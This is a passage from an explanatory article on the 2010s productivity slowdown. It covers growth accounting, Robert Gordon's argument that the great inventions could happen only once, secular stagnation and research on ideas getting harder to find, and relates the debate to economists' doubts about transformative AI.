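# The 2010s Productivity Slowdown Debate and Economists' Doubts about Transformative AI

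## Productivity growth and its slowdown after 2005

Around 2005, growth in output per hour worked fell sharply in the United States, and by the end of that decade it was slow in every large rich economy. It stayed slow through the 2010s, while smartphones, cloud computing and machine learning spread. Economists disagreed about the reason. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University argued that the inventions that raised living standards most could happen only once, and that digital technology had a smaller effect. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the economic historian Joel Mokyr, expected larger gains to come. Others suspected that the statistics were inaccurate, or blamed weak spending after the 2008 financial crisis.

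The dispute later influenced an argument about artificial intelligence. Some forecasters expect "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Economists who doubted them could point to a decade in which growth figures were poor despite impressive technology.

### Labor productivity, TFP and growth accounting

Labor productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. Its growth rate is roughly the growth rate of output minus that of hours, so if output rises by 3 percent and hours by 2 percent, labor productivity rises by about 1 percent.

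An hour of work can come to yield more for several reasons. The worker may have better equipment or more schooling, or the firm may have found a better way to do the job. Growth accounting splits the total among these sources. Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic (2023), in *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies*, use the standard equation, which in words reads:

growth of output per hour = α × (growth of capital − growth of hours) + (1 − α) × growth of labor composition + growth of TFP

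Owners of capital receive a share α of income, and workers receive the remaining 1 − α. Under competition, each input earns what it adds to output, so if capital earns 38 percent of income, 1 percent more capital should add about 0.38 percent to output. The first term on the right is capital deepening, the gain from giving each hour of work more equipment, buildings and software. Labor composition is an index of the workforce's education and experience. The last term, total factor productivity (TFP), is output per unit of combined inputs, which US statisticians have also called multifactor productivity.

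Statisticians can't observe TFP directly, so they measure everything else in the equation and calculate TFP as the remainder. For example, according to figures the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published in 2021, business output grew by 2.1 percent a year between 2005 and 2018 and hours by 0.7 percent, so labor productivity grew by 1.4 percent. Capital grew by 2.5 percent a year, or 1.8 percent faster than hours. Multiplying that difference by capital's share of 0.38 gives a contribution of 0.7 percentage points. A better educated and more experienced workforce added 0.3 points. TFP growth was therefore 1.4 − 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4 percent a year.

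The same calculation for 1997–2005 gives labor productivity growth of 3.3 percent, with 1.7 points from TFP and 1.3 from capital deepening. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 65 percent of the fall in growth between the two periods to slower TFP growth and 34 percent to weaker capital deepening.

That split probably understates TFP's part. Firms buy equipment when they have profitable uses for it, and they need less of it when TFP growth slows, so some of the missing capital results from slow TFP growth. To allow for this, Fernald and colleagues prefer a version of the equation that compares the growth of capital with the growth of output instead of hours, and divides TFP growth by labor's share. With the Bureau's figures in that version, TFP's contribution drops from about 2.5 points a year to about 0.6, and this drop accounts for the entire slowdown.

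TFP covers more than technology. Because it is a residual, it also includes better management, the movement of workers from less productive industries to more productive ones, how hard people work, and any errors in the other measurements. Economists can therefore use a fall in TFP growth to locate the slowdown in the growth accounts, but not to identify its cause.

### The American record

Gordon (2018), in *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, measured growth in the whole US economy between years with similar unemployment, so that booms and recessions would not distort the rates. Output per hour grew by 2.82 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, 1.75 percent from 1970 to 2006, and 0.97 percent from 2006 to 2016.

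These small differences compound over time. Output per hour doubles in about 25 years at 2.82 percent a year, in 40 years at 1.75 percent, and in about 72 years at 0.97 percent. Over a fifty-year working life, output per hour would quadruple at the highest rate and grow by about 60 percent at the lowest.

"Explosive growth" is a term for economic growth many times faster than the recent norm. The economist William Nordhaus set his threshold at 20 percent a year, a rate that doubles an economy's total output in just under four years.

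Gordon's middle period runs together two very different stretches. Fernald (2016), in *Reassessing Longer-Run U.S. Growth*, separated them, again for the whole economy:

| Period | Growth of output per hour (percent a year) | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–73 | 2.76 | 25 |
| 1973–95 | 1.28 | 54 |
| 1995–2004 | 2.51 | 28 |
| 2004–15 | 1.07 | 65 |

Productivity growth slowed twice, in the early 1970s and the mid-2000s, and revived for about nine years in between. Most economists credit the revival to computers and the internet, the usual recent examples of a general purpose technology. Such a technology is used across most of the economy and prompts further inventions, as steam power and electricity did.

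The productivity gains seem to have come in two steps, according to *The Pre-Great Recession Slowdown in Productivity* (Cette, Fernald and Mojon, 2016). In the late 1990s, the industries that made computers, chips and communications equipment were only about 6 percent of the economy but supplied more than half of its TFP growth. In the early 2000s, the gains moved to industries that used the equipment, such as retailing and wholesaling, where firms had reorganized their stock-keeping and supply chains around it. After a retailer has made these changes, further improvements tend to be smaller.

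At the time, many people thought the fast growth was permanent. It had continued through the 2001 recession, and in 2002 productivity in nonfarm business rose by 4.3 percent. By 2006, productivity growth had slowed to 1.1 percent.

The size of the slowdown depends on the comparison period. In Fernald's figures, growth fell by more than half from its 1995–2004 rate, but was only 0.2 percentage points below its 1973–95 rate. Fernald concludes that slow growth is normal and the revival was the exception. He cites a statistical model by James Kahn and Robert Rich in which US productivity growth switches between a fast state of about 3 percent and a slow one of about 1¼ percent. The data show this pattern, but two fast and two slow periods since 1948 are weak evidence that either rate is normal, and even weaker evidence for predicting when the next switch will come.

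### Why figures for the 2010s differ

Most published estimates of productivity growth in the 2010s fall between about 1.0 and 1.5 percent a year, and a few are lower. They differ partly because they cover different sectors. Gordon and Fernald use the whole economy, while the most quoted official series covers only nonfarm business, which makes up about 76 percent of GDP and excludes farms, government, nonprofit institutions and households. Statisticians cannot measure productivity well in much of the excluded sectors, so they have to assume a rate of growth there.

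The average growth rate also depends on the years chosen. Firms cut hours faster than output during the recession, and nonfarm business productivity rose by 3.6 percent in 2009 and 3.4 percent in 2010. An average that starts in 2010 rather than 2007 leaves out this jump. That is how the Congressional Research Service (2016) got 0.8 percent a year when it counted from the end of the recession.

Estimates of productivity growth also change as the government revises its data. The Center for Jobs (2018), citing Labor Department figures at the time, gave an average of 1.2 percent a year for 2007–17. The annual rates that the government published three years later average about 1.3 percent for the same period. The latest official average, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), is 1.5 percent, but it also covers 2018 and 2019.

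| Growth (percent a year) | Sector | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | Whole economy | 2010–15 | Fernald |
| 0.8 | Nonfarm business | 2010–18 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 0.97 | Whole economy | 2006–16 | Gordon |
| 1.07 | Whole economy | 2004–15 | Fernald |
| 1.2 | Nonfarm business | 2007–17, as published in 2018 | Center for Jobs |
| 1.3 | Nonfarm business | 2005–18, as published in 2021 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
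| 1.5 | Nonfarm business | End of 2007 to end of 2019, as published in 2026 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

A fair comparison keeps the sector fixed. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, does so in a 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, and gets about 1.5 percent a year for the 2010s against nearly 3 percent for 1995–2004. Fernald's whole-economy rates fall by slightly more than half. On either basis the slowdown is far larger than the revisions. (Whether the official methods miss some kinds of output altogether is a separate dispute.)

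A modest shortfall in productivity growth can add up to a large loss of output over many years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that slower growth since 2005 had cost US nonfarm business $10.9 trillion in output, or $95,000 per worker.

### Other rich countries

Fernald and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Spain. They left out government, health, education and real estate, where countries measure output differently. American TFP rose by 14 percent in total between 1995 and 2007, and by 2 percent over the next twelve years. After 2007, TFP shrank in Britain and France and barely grew in Germany. In Italy and Spain, it had already been falling since the mid-1990s.

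The start of the European slowdown is harder to date. For decades after the Second World War, European firms could grow quickly by adopting methods that American firms already used. Cette and colleagues found that this catch-up had ended by the mid-1990s, and they date the important slowdown outside the United States to about ten years before the American one. They attribute part of it to labor and product regulations that made it harder for firms to reorganize around computers. For Italy and Spain, they also blame cheap credit around the launch of the euro, which kept capital flowing to inefficient firms.

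The later, partly revised data in the 2023 comparison fit this account less well. They show TFP growth in Germany and France picking up after 1995, much as it did in America. Successive editions of the main European database put German TFP growth for 1995–2007 at anywhere from 0.7 to 1.7 percent a year. With revisions that large, nobody can say with much confidence which European country slowed first or by how much. It is much better established that TFP growth was poor in all of them after 2007.

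### A slowdown that began before the crisis

The financial crisis is the most obvious possible cause of the slowdown. The US recession began at the end of 2007 and turned into a worldwide slump after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. When managers are afraid and cannot borrow, they put off research, training and new equipment, which hurts their firms' productivity later.

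In *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, Fernald (2014) showed that U.S. labor productivity and TFP had both slowed before the recession started. Break tests estimate when a series' average growth rate changed and check whether chance alone could explain a change that large. Cette and colleagues report break dates between 2003 and 2006, depending on the series, with margins of error that mostly exclude the recession. Later tests cited by Fernald and colleagues put the break just after the first quarter of 2006.

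The slowdown was already visible in official data in February 2008, seven months before Lehman failed. That month, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported productivity growth of 1.0 percent for 2006 and 1.6 percent for 2007, down from an average of 3.0 percent a year in 2000–05. The bureau's *Multifactor Productivity Trends, 2007* (2009) later put TFP growth in private nonfarm business at 0.2 percent in 2007, the lowest since 1995.

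A subtler version of the crisis explanation is that the preceding boom may have drawn capital and workers into housing and finance, where productivity was poor. Cette and colleagues tested this by excluding construction, real estate, finance and natural resources. TFP growth still fell sharply after 2004 in the remaining three quarters of the economy. It fell most in trade, transport, information and business services, which use information technology heavily, as one would expect if the gains from computers were running out.

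This is good evidence that the crisis did not start the American slowdown, but weaker evidence about why the slowdown lasted. Productivity growth is so erratic that Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson, whose estimate Fernald quotes, put the 90 percent range for a ten-year average at zero to 3¼ percent. Three slow years alone would have been weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, and growth might have recovered without the crisis. In Europe, the dates can't even show whether the crisis started the slowdown. New methods seem to take three or four years to cross the Atlantic, so an American slowdown in 2005 would have reached Europe in about 2008, at the same time as the crisis.

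### Summers and secular stagnation

Lawrence Summers, a Harvard economist and former US Treasury secretary, offered a rival explanation in 2013. He revived the term "secular stagnation", which Alvin Hansen had coined in the 1930s for an economy where spending stays too weak for full employment over many years. Normally, when people want to save more than firms want to invest, interest rates fall until the two match. Summers argued that the rate needed to match them had dropped so low, perhaps below zero, that central banks could no longer reach it. Sales then stay weak, so firms build and invent less, and people who are out of work for years lose their skills. In time the economy's capacity shrinks to match its spending, so on this view slow productivity growth is largely a result of weak demand.

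There is considerable support for this explanation. The recovery was so weak that eleven years after the 2007 peak, US output was only 19 percent above it, slightly less than the 20 percent gain in the eleven years after 1929. Business capital grew 4.5 percent a year in 1997–2005 and 2.5 percent a year in 2005–18. Summers also argued that if the problem were the economy's inability to produce enough, inflation should have been rising, but it was low through most of the 2010s.

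The timing of the slowdown is weaker evidence against Summers's explanation than against the view that the financial crisis caused it. Summers thought demand had been too weak before 2008 as well, and that only a housing bubble had hidden the weakness. But productivity growth had already dropped by 2006, when unemployment was 4.6 percent. A theory in which idle workers and unsold goods reduce productivity does not easily explain a slowdown that began when there were few of either.

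Low interest rates fit both theories. When productivity grows slowly, firms have fewer investments worth borrowing for, so rates fall. Fernald treats a low neutral rate of interest as an effect of slow growth, while Summers treats it as the cause.

Earlier recessions offer a more direct test, and Fernald and colleagues review several studies of them. Olivier Blanchard looked at recessions that followed deliberate efforts to lower inflation in 22 advanced countries over 50 years. Unemployment was still higher as much as 14 years later, but he found little sign of lasting damage to productivity. Nicholas Oulton and María Sebastiá-Barriel studied financial crises and found that in advanced economies employment stayed permanently lower while TFP typically recovered. Òscar Jordà and colleagues, however, used data from 17 advanced economies going back to 1890 and found that tight monetary policy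 holds down TFP for years. Theirs is the minority result, and it is unclear why it differs.

Summers's thesis is about total output, whose growth slowed by more than productivity growth did. In Gordon's figures, US GDP growth fell by 1.82 percentage points between 1970–2006 and 2006–16. Slower productivity growth accounts for 0.78 points and slower growth in hours worked for 1.04. The best-documented effects of weak demand are on hours worked, but Gordon attributes most of the decline in the share of adults working or looking for work to the retirement of the baby-boom generation.

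## Gordon's case that the great inventions could happen only once

Gordon attributed slow growth to the inventions themselves. In 2000, at the height of the internet boom, he doubted that computers would raise living standards as much as electricity had. He developed that doubt into a general argument about growth in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), expanded the argument into a book, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), and extended it to robots and AI in his 2018 paper.

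Since Robert Solow's work on growth theory in the 1950s, economists have usually treated growth as a process that continues forever. Gordon starts from the fact that there was almost no growth for most of history. Output per person in Britain grew by about 0.2 percent a year between 1300 and 1700. Growth in the leading economy, first Britain and later the United States, sped up after 1750, peaked in the middle of the twentieth century and has slowed since.

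He attributes this rise and fall to the inventions available. A few inventions matter far more than the rest, and the most important ones arrived close together in the late nineteenth century. By about 1970, Americans had largely finished putting them to use. Many of the benefits could happen only once, and digital technology has not produced others as large. The United States also faces "headwinds", Gordon's word for forces other than innovation that slow the growth of living standards.

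### Three industrial revolutions

| Revolution | Dates of the main inventions | Main inventions | Growth of US output per hour in the period Gordon links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1750–1830 | Steam engine, cotton spinning, early railroads | 0.7 percent a year, 1872–91 |
| Second | 1870–1900 | Electricity, internal combustion engine, running water and indoor plumbing, telephone, chemicals | 2.3 percent a year, 1891–1972 |
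| Third | 1960 onward | Computers, the web, mobile phones | 2.5 percent a year, 1996–2004 |

By Gordon's account, two inventions of the second industrial revolution, electric light and a workable internal combustion engine, appeared within three months of each other in late 1879. Their effects took about a century to spread because each invention made others possible. Electricity led to elevators, power tools and refrigerators, and the engine led to trucks and aircraft, then to highways, suburbs and supermarkets. No American home had electricity in 1880. By 1940 nearly every urban home did, and 94 percent had water and sewer pipes, according to *The end of economic growth*, an extract from Gordon's book (Gordon, 2016).

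Television, air conditioning and the interstate highways were the last large follow-ups to the great inventions, and most of their effect on productivity had come by 1970. Later improvements were smaller, such as ring roads around cities and central air conditioning in place of window units. Growth in output per hour fell to 1.4 percent a year in 1972–96.

Computers were already replacing clerical labor in those years. Telephone companies began producing bills from punch cards around 1960, airlines had electronic reservation systems in the 1970s, and cash machines and bar-code scanners were spreading by 1980. Gordon adopts the explanation of the economist Daniel Sichel, among others, for why this barely showed in the totals: computers were still too small a part of the country's capital. The web brought the revival of the late 1990s, but by Gordon's dates it lasted only eight years, and growth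 was back at 1.3 percent in 2004–12. (The book dates the revival to 1994–2004, and the 2018 paper to 1996–2006.)

Gordon also compares the level of American output per hour in 2012, which was $53.90 in 2005 prices, with two hypothetical levels. It would have been $49.60 if productivity had kept growing at its 1972–96 rate, and $83.20 at its 1948–72 rate. The digital revival therefore made up about 13 percent of the gap between those two figures. The choice of 1948–72 makes the second revolution look especially strong. The digital revival would have made up about a fifth of the gap if he had used the 2.3 percent annual growth he gives for all of 1891–1972.

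Gordon thinks the third revolution faded quickly because its scope was narrow. It changed office work in every industry, but each change, such as a library replacing its card catalog, could happen only once, and most were over by about 2005. In Gordon's view, computers did much less for industries that make or move physical things, such as construction, mining and transportation, or for health care and education. Products that became popular after 2000, such as the iPod and the smartphone, gave people more to do in their free time but saved little labor at work.

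He adds that all business and household spending on electronic entertainment, communications and information technology came to only about 7 percent of GDP in 2014. That share is weak evidence that these technologies have a small effect, because households spend very little on running water, which Gordon ranks among the most important inventions in history.

The dates also fit his theory less neatly than the averages suggest. Electricity, cars and plumbing were spreading fast through American cities between 1906 and 1928, when growth was slow. Gordon calls this a puzzle and suspects measurement problems. In the book he relies mainly on the economic historian Paul David's idea that factories needed decades to make good use of electric motors.

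TFP then rose sharply between 1929 and 1950, a period that includes the Great Depression and the Second World War. Gordon (2016), in *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, attributes the rise to unions, higher wages and shorter hours in the 1930s, and to what manufacturers learned from producing at full capacity during the war. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts objected that private research and highway investment fell during the war, while regulation had expanded enormously. If Gordon is right about these years, some of the growth he contrasts with the digital era came from politics and war rather than the inventions of 1870–1900.

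### Gains with a natural limit

Before the railroads, nobody traveled faster than a horse or a sailing ship. In 1958 the Boeing 707 carried passengers at 550 miles an hour, and airliners now fly slightly slower to save fuel. Indoor temperatures used to swing between freezing and stifling, until central heating and air conditioning kept them at about 72 degrees Fahrenheit all year. The United States went from 75 percent rural to 80 percent urban. In 1885 the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water. Plumbing ended that work, an improvement that could happen only once.

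Gordon finds the same pattern in paid work. He classified census occupations as pleasant or unpleasant, counting farming, manual labor and domestic service as unpleasant. By this crude measure, 87 percent of jobs were unpleasant in 1870 and 22 percent in 2010. Life expectancy also rose three times as fast in the first half of the twentieth century as in the second, largely because clean water and safer food prevented many child deaths.

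These limits are of different kinds, and Gordon's examples are strongest where people already have all they could want of something. More heating adds nothing once a room is comfortable. The share of people living in towns cannot exceed 100 percent, and infant mortality cannot fall below zero. Speed has no such ceiling. Concorde carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned so much fuel that few people could afford to fly on it. Air travel stopped getting faster because higher speeds cost too much with the technology available, and a cheaper method could let speeds rise again.

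### Running water or the iPad

In his talks, Gordon asked audiences to choose between two options. Under option A, they could keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, including a laptop with access to Amazon, but nothing invented since. Under option B, they could have everything invented up to 2012, including Facebook and the iPad, but would have to haul water into the house and walk to an outhouse, even at three in the morning in the rain. People usually laughed because option A was so obviously better.

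The choice shows which one people would rather keep. It is convincing evidence that they value one nineteenth-century invention more than ten years of new gadgets, and that excitement about a product is a poor guide to its importance.

Option A lets people keep the computer, the web, email and the mobile phone, so the choice does not compare the second industrial revolution with the third. To compare the two, people would have to give up everything digital since 1960, including the systems that banks and hospitals depend on. Many might still choose to keep running water, but the decision would be harder.

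The choice also compares the total value of inventions rather than their effect on growth, which is the subject of the dispute. Running water stopped adding much to American growth once nearly every home had it. Growth now depends on how much each year's new technology adds for people who already have plumbing. And a preference between two sets of existing inventions can't show what inventors will produce next.

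### Six headwinds and an "exercise in subtraction"

Americans' income per person grew by 1.9 percent a year between 1860 and 2007. Many readers oversimplified Gordon's 2012 paper as a forecast that this rate would fall to 0.2 percent, the paper's best-known number.

Gordon started with the period 1987–2007, when GDP per person grew about 1.8 percent a year, and assumed that innovation would continue to support that rate. He called this assumption optimistic because those two decades included the internet revival. He then subtracted an amount for each of six headwinds.

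| Step | Reason | Growth left (percent a year) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Innovation continues as in 1987–2007 | 1.8 | Data |
| Demography | Baby boomers retire, so hours worked per person fall | 1.6 | Government projections of the labor force |
| Education | Schooling no longer rises as it did | 1.4 | Estimates by Dale Jorgenson and collaborators |
| Inequality | Top earners take a growing share of income | 0.9 | Trend of the previous two decades, extended |
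| Globalization | Foreign workers compete for middle-level jobs | 0.7 | Gordon's assumption |
| Energy and environment | Higher energy taxes leave households less to spend | 0.5 | Gordon's assumption |
| Debt | Households and government repay what they borrowed | 0.2 | Gordon's assumption |

Only the starting point is a measurement of GDP growth. The 1.4 percent is a forecast for 2007–27 that Gordon made in 2006, before the crisis. From the inequality step onward, he switches from GDP per person to consumption per person among the bottom 99 percent of earners. His evidence for the inequality step is that average household income grew by 1.3 percent a year in 1993–2008, but by 0.75 percent for the bottom 99 percent. For the last three steps, he offers amounts he considers plausible. He writes that the particular numbers don't matter, and that he chose 0.2 percent for "shock value" because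 it was Britain's growth rate between 1300 and 1700.

The paper also gives 0.2 percent as the growth rate of GDP per person in 2100. That figure comes from a smooth curve Gordon drew through the history of growth, which rises to the mid-twentieth century and then declines. Even on this curve, which he called a "provocative fantasy", GDP per person would reach $87,000 in 2100, nearly double the $44,800 of 2007. A reviewer of the book in The New York Review of Books likewise wrote that Gordon's later forecasts were for living standards to rise more slowly, not to fall.

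None of the 1.6 points that Gordon subtracts comes from weaker innovation. Only the education step, worth 0.2 points, clearly concerns output per hour. Demography reduces hours, and most of the rest concerns who receives the income or how much of it they can spend. In *Robert Gordon's Cassandra World* (2014), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, similarly argued that Gordon's follow-up paper, "The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth", had little to do with economic growth and was really about taxes, transfers and inequality.

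The criticism is fair when applied to the titles. But Gordon had said in 2012 that he was changing the measure, and that the final subtractions would not necessarily reduce GDP growth. He wanted to know how fast most Americans' living standards would rise, which depends partly on who receives the income.

Gordon makes two independent arguments. He argues that the most valuable inventions have already happened, and that ordinary Americans will gain less from whatever inventions come next. Bruegel's *Blogs review* (2014), a round-up of the debate from a Brussels think tank, described his follow-up paper as arguing that growth would slow considerably even if innovation did not.

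The book gives a more careful forecast, and here the history of invention does affect the numbers.

| Growth (percent a year) | 1920–2014, actual | 2015–40, Gordon's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.26 | 1.20 |
| Output per person | 2.11 | 0.80 |
| Median income per person | 1.82 | 0.40 |
| Median income per person after taxes and benefits | 1.69 | 0.30 |

To forecast growth in output per hour, Gordon averaged the growth rates of 1970–94 and 2004–15, which gave 1.38 percent a year, and subtracted 0.18 points for slower gains in education. He left out 1994–2004 because he thought its growth was unlikely to recur. He then subtracted 0.4 points for falling hours per person, 0.4 for rising inequality, and 0.1 for the higher taxes or lower benefits that an aging population would require. He no longer made separate deductions for globalization and energy.

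Later data changed the relative size of the headwinds. The income figures Gordon cited in 2018 included taxes and government benefits, which the older ones had left out. Average income in the newer figures grew faster than that of the bottom 90 percent by 0.33 percentage points a year in 1970–2014, and by 0.25 points after 2000. That makes the inequality headwind about half as large as in the 2012 exercise. Demography turned out worse than he had assumed. Hours per person aged 16 and over fell by 0.62 percent a year between 2006 and 2016, and output per person in that age group grew by just 0.35 percent a year. As with total GDP, much of the slowdown came from fewer hours of work, and that part is not evidence about whether inventors are running out of important things to invent.

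### Robots, driverless cars and AI

In his 2012 paper, Gordon mentioned Google's driverless car as one of the marvels to expect soon. By 2018, others were forecasting a "Fourth Industrial Revolution" and mass unemployment caused by machines. Gordon named four technologies that might raise productivity over the next 25 years: 3-D printing, driverless vehicles, robots and AI. He wrote that robots and AI were replacing workers slowly and in a minority of industries, and that their impact was "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

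Gordon's evidence was mostly about what machines could do at the time. General Motors had introduced an industrial robot in 1961, but more than fifty years later robots were still rare outside factories and warehouses. Gordon played a game of "find the robot" in shops, hotels and hospitals, and never found one. At a Pentagon contest in 2015, about two dozen teams entered robots that had to climb steps, turn a valve and use a drill. The winning robot took 45 minutes to do what a person could have done in ten at most. Driverless cars could not yet cope with snow-covered lane markings or unmarked rural roads. Even a self-driving truck would need someone to carry the parcels to the door.

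Gordon argued that AI was already familiar. Customer-service lines used voice recognition, Amazon recommended books, and travel websites had replaced most travel agents. Legal search software had made jobs for young lawyers scarcer, and radiology programs worked alongside radiologists. All this had been going on for at least two decades without any visible jump in productivity. Business leaders polled by the consulting firm McKinsey reported that big data and advanced analytics had raised their revenue or cut their costs by less than 1 percent.

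Gordon also attacked a well-known estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. He read it as a prediction that those jobs would disappear within 20 years, yet the economy added 10.1 million jobs in the four years after they first published it in 2013. Frey and Osborne had not forecast how many jobs would disappear by any particular date, so the job figures are less damaging to them than Gordon thought.

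Gordon's account describes the mid-2010s well but is much less secure as a forecast to the early 2040s. He wrote it more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he assumed that later AI would affect the economy much as recommendation software and phone menus had. His own history of computers is another reason for caution about the forecast. Businesses used computers from about 1960, but productivity growth did not revive until 1996. An observer in 1985 could have pointed to 25 years of disappointing results and would have failed to foresee the revival, which Gordon attributes to computers and the internet.

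### Cowen's Great Stagnation

A year before Gordon's paper, Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made a related argument in his short book *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He wrote that Americans had long enjoyed "low-hanging fruit", meaning gains that came easily. Settlers had free land. Many bright children had left school early, so educating them brought large returns. And the inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries could be improved for decades. Cowen argued that Americans had used up most of these easy gains by the 1970s, and that median incomes had grown slowly since then as a result.

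ITIF's *No More Growth?* (2012), a critique of Gordon's paper, cited Cowen as an example of those who saw stagnation and Brynjolfsson as an example of those who expected strong productivity growth. Cowen and Gordon largely agree about the past but differ on what comes next. Cowen's subtitle promises that America "Will (Eventually) Feel Better", and he treats the stagnation as a plateau that lasts until scientists and engineers produce another set of major breakthroughs. Gordon forecasts no such recovery. The slow growth of the 2010s could do little to favor one view over the other, since both predicted it and Cowen's "eventually" has no date.

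### From past inventions to future ones

Every invention happens only once, yet American growth sped up in the century after the railroad appeared because people invented other things. Growth will stay slow only if no unmet needs remain that new technology could meet on a scale similar to indoor plumbing.

Gordon supports this further claim by reviewing the main areas of life since 1970. He finds that food became more varied but not fundamentally different, and that the microwave oven was the only important new kitchen appliance. Cars became safer and more convenient but did the same job, and medicine advanced more slowly than it had between 1940 and 1970. These findings are good evidence that progress outside electronics slowed, but weaker evidence about what remains to be invented, because they cover only about 45 years of invention.

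The economic historian Gregory Clark, commenting on the book, gave another reason for pessimism. Services make up 80 percent of the American economy, and many service jobs, such as cooking, serving food and cleaning, have changed so little that a worker from the fourteenth century could do them after brief training. More than 80 percent of corporate research spending goes to industries that produce less than 5 percent of output. Gordon welcomed the argument as going beyond his own. But the same facts show how much room for improvement is left. A technology that made cooking, cleaning and care much less laborious would affect a far larger part of the economy than the digital revolution did.

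Gordon also has no theory of when important inventions arrive together. Daron Acemoglu, Jacob Moscona and James Robinson suggested that American institutions helped produce the burst of invention after 1870. Gordon disagreed because patent law and similar institutions had been fairly stable. He said that inventors were responding to the technological opportunities of the time. If he is right, economists have little basis for saying how likely another such cluster is in any given half-century. Benjamin Friedman, another commentator on the book, quoted the nineteenth-century writer Francis Wayland, who asked what reason there was to assume "that the gifts of God are exhausted".

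Gordon denies having said that innovation is over. His forecast of 1.20 percent annual productivity growth is close to the US rate in 1970–94 and 2004–15, and technology kept advancing in both periods. He describes the recent pace of innovation as frenetic and notes that patents issued rose by 28 percent between 2006 and 2016. But he questions how much each new idea adds to productivity, and he cites research showing that ideas have become harder to find. He answers the long record of failed pessimism, such as Western Union's dismissal of the telephone in 1876, by pointing out that optimists have been wrong too. In the late 1940s they expected every family to own a vertical take-off aircraft within a generation.

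In *Two Books for the Price of One*, Sichel (2016) reviewed Gordon's book as two works, one on the past and one on the future. Gordon (2016) replied in *Comments on Daniel Sichel’s Review Article* that it was mainly about the past. This is a reasonable defense of the book, but it does not strengthen his forecast.

Gordon's most interesting reply is a calculation answering Mokyr, who had written that technology could change life in the foreseeable future as much as it had in the century and a half since the Civil War. Gordon took the foreseeable future to be 50 years. Output per hour had grown by roughly 2 percent a year since 1865, so fitting 150 years of change into 50 would require growth of about 6 percent a year, for an almost twentyfold increase. No large rich country has come near that pace over half a century, and the calculation is a useful check on loose claims about a new industrial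 revolution. But Gordon chose the 50-year period himself, and he measured change in people's lives by productivity, although his own book argues that GDP figures missed much of the benefit of clean water and of the fall in infant deaths.

Gordon's forecast for 2015–40 depends less on the uniqueness of past inventions than his book might suggest. If he had included the internet revival in his base period, his starting rate would have been the 1.62 percent a year of 1970–2014 instead of 1.38, and his forecast would have been 1.44 percent instead of 1.20. Over 25 years, that would make output per hour about 6 percent higher in 2040. A second boom on the scale of the internet would therefore make his forecast somewhat too low, and only a technology with a much larger effect on productivity could make it badly wrong.

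## The rising cost of new ideas

Another pessimistic explanation for slow growth is that useful ideas keep coming but take more and more work to find. Growth then slows when countries add researchers less quickly. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) gathered the best-known evidence for this view. Gordon accepts it as a partial explanation for the slowdown, alongside his own argument about inventions that could happen only once.

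### Growth per researcher

Bloom and colleagues start from an identity, which is true by definition:

growth of productivity = research productivity × research effort

Research effort is the effective number of researchers, estimated by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the average wage of highly skilled workers. A laboratory that spends $10 million when such workers earn $100,000 counts as 100 researchers, even if some of the money buys equipment. Dividing by consumer prices instead would overstate the increase in research effort, because scientists' pay tends to rise faster than prices.

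They measure growth by whatever suits the field, such as crop yields or TFP. Research productivity is growth divided by effort. Like TFP, it is a residual, so anything that slows growth will lower it, even if the cause has nothing to do with ideas.

### Moore's law

Moore's law, named after the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That is growth of about 35 percent a year, compounded continuously, and chipmakers kept it up for four decades. Over the same period they greatly increased their research. Bloom and colleagues added up R&D spending at dozens of semiconductor firms and found that research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. With effort in 1971 set to 1, the identity gives:

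- 1971: growth of 35 percent = research productivity of 35 × effort of 1
- 2014: growth of 35 percent = research productivity of 1.9 × effort of 18

Research productivity in semiconductors fell by almost 7 percent a year, halving about every ten years. If it had stayed constant, an 18-fold increase in research would have raised annual growth in the number of transistors on a chip from 35 percent to 630 percent, and the number would have doubled about every 40 days.

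### Crops, medicine, firms and the whole economy

American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew an average of about 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research to improve them grew between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. An essay in an OECD book on science reports that broader measures of American farm technology also slowed, and that changes in climate or pests do not easily explain the slowdown.

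For medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved by better treatment with the number of scientific articles or clinical trials. Between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved per 100,000 people by each cancer trial fell from more than eight to about one, though research productivity on cancer had risen in the previous decade. Counts of trials and articles are also a cruder measure of effort than spending, because trials vary in size.

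"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compared individual firms' R&D spending with growth in their sales and other measures of size, and found that research productivity had fallen at most of them. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen more than 20-fold since the 1930s while total factor productivity growth has been flat or falling, so research productivity has fallen by about 5 percent a year. A review of the study on the blog Nintil cites a follow-up by Philipp Böing and Paul Hünermund, who applied the same method outside the United States and got a similar result.

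### Jones's growth model

Charles Jones, who co-wrote the study, had built a theory of growth around this pattern in the 1990s. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) sets out the theory, which starts from Paul Romer's observation that any number of people can use an idea at once. A million workers need a million computers, but someone has to write their spreadsheet program only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, which depends on how many people look for new ones.

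Jones writes the production of ideas as

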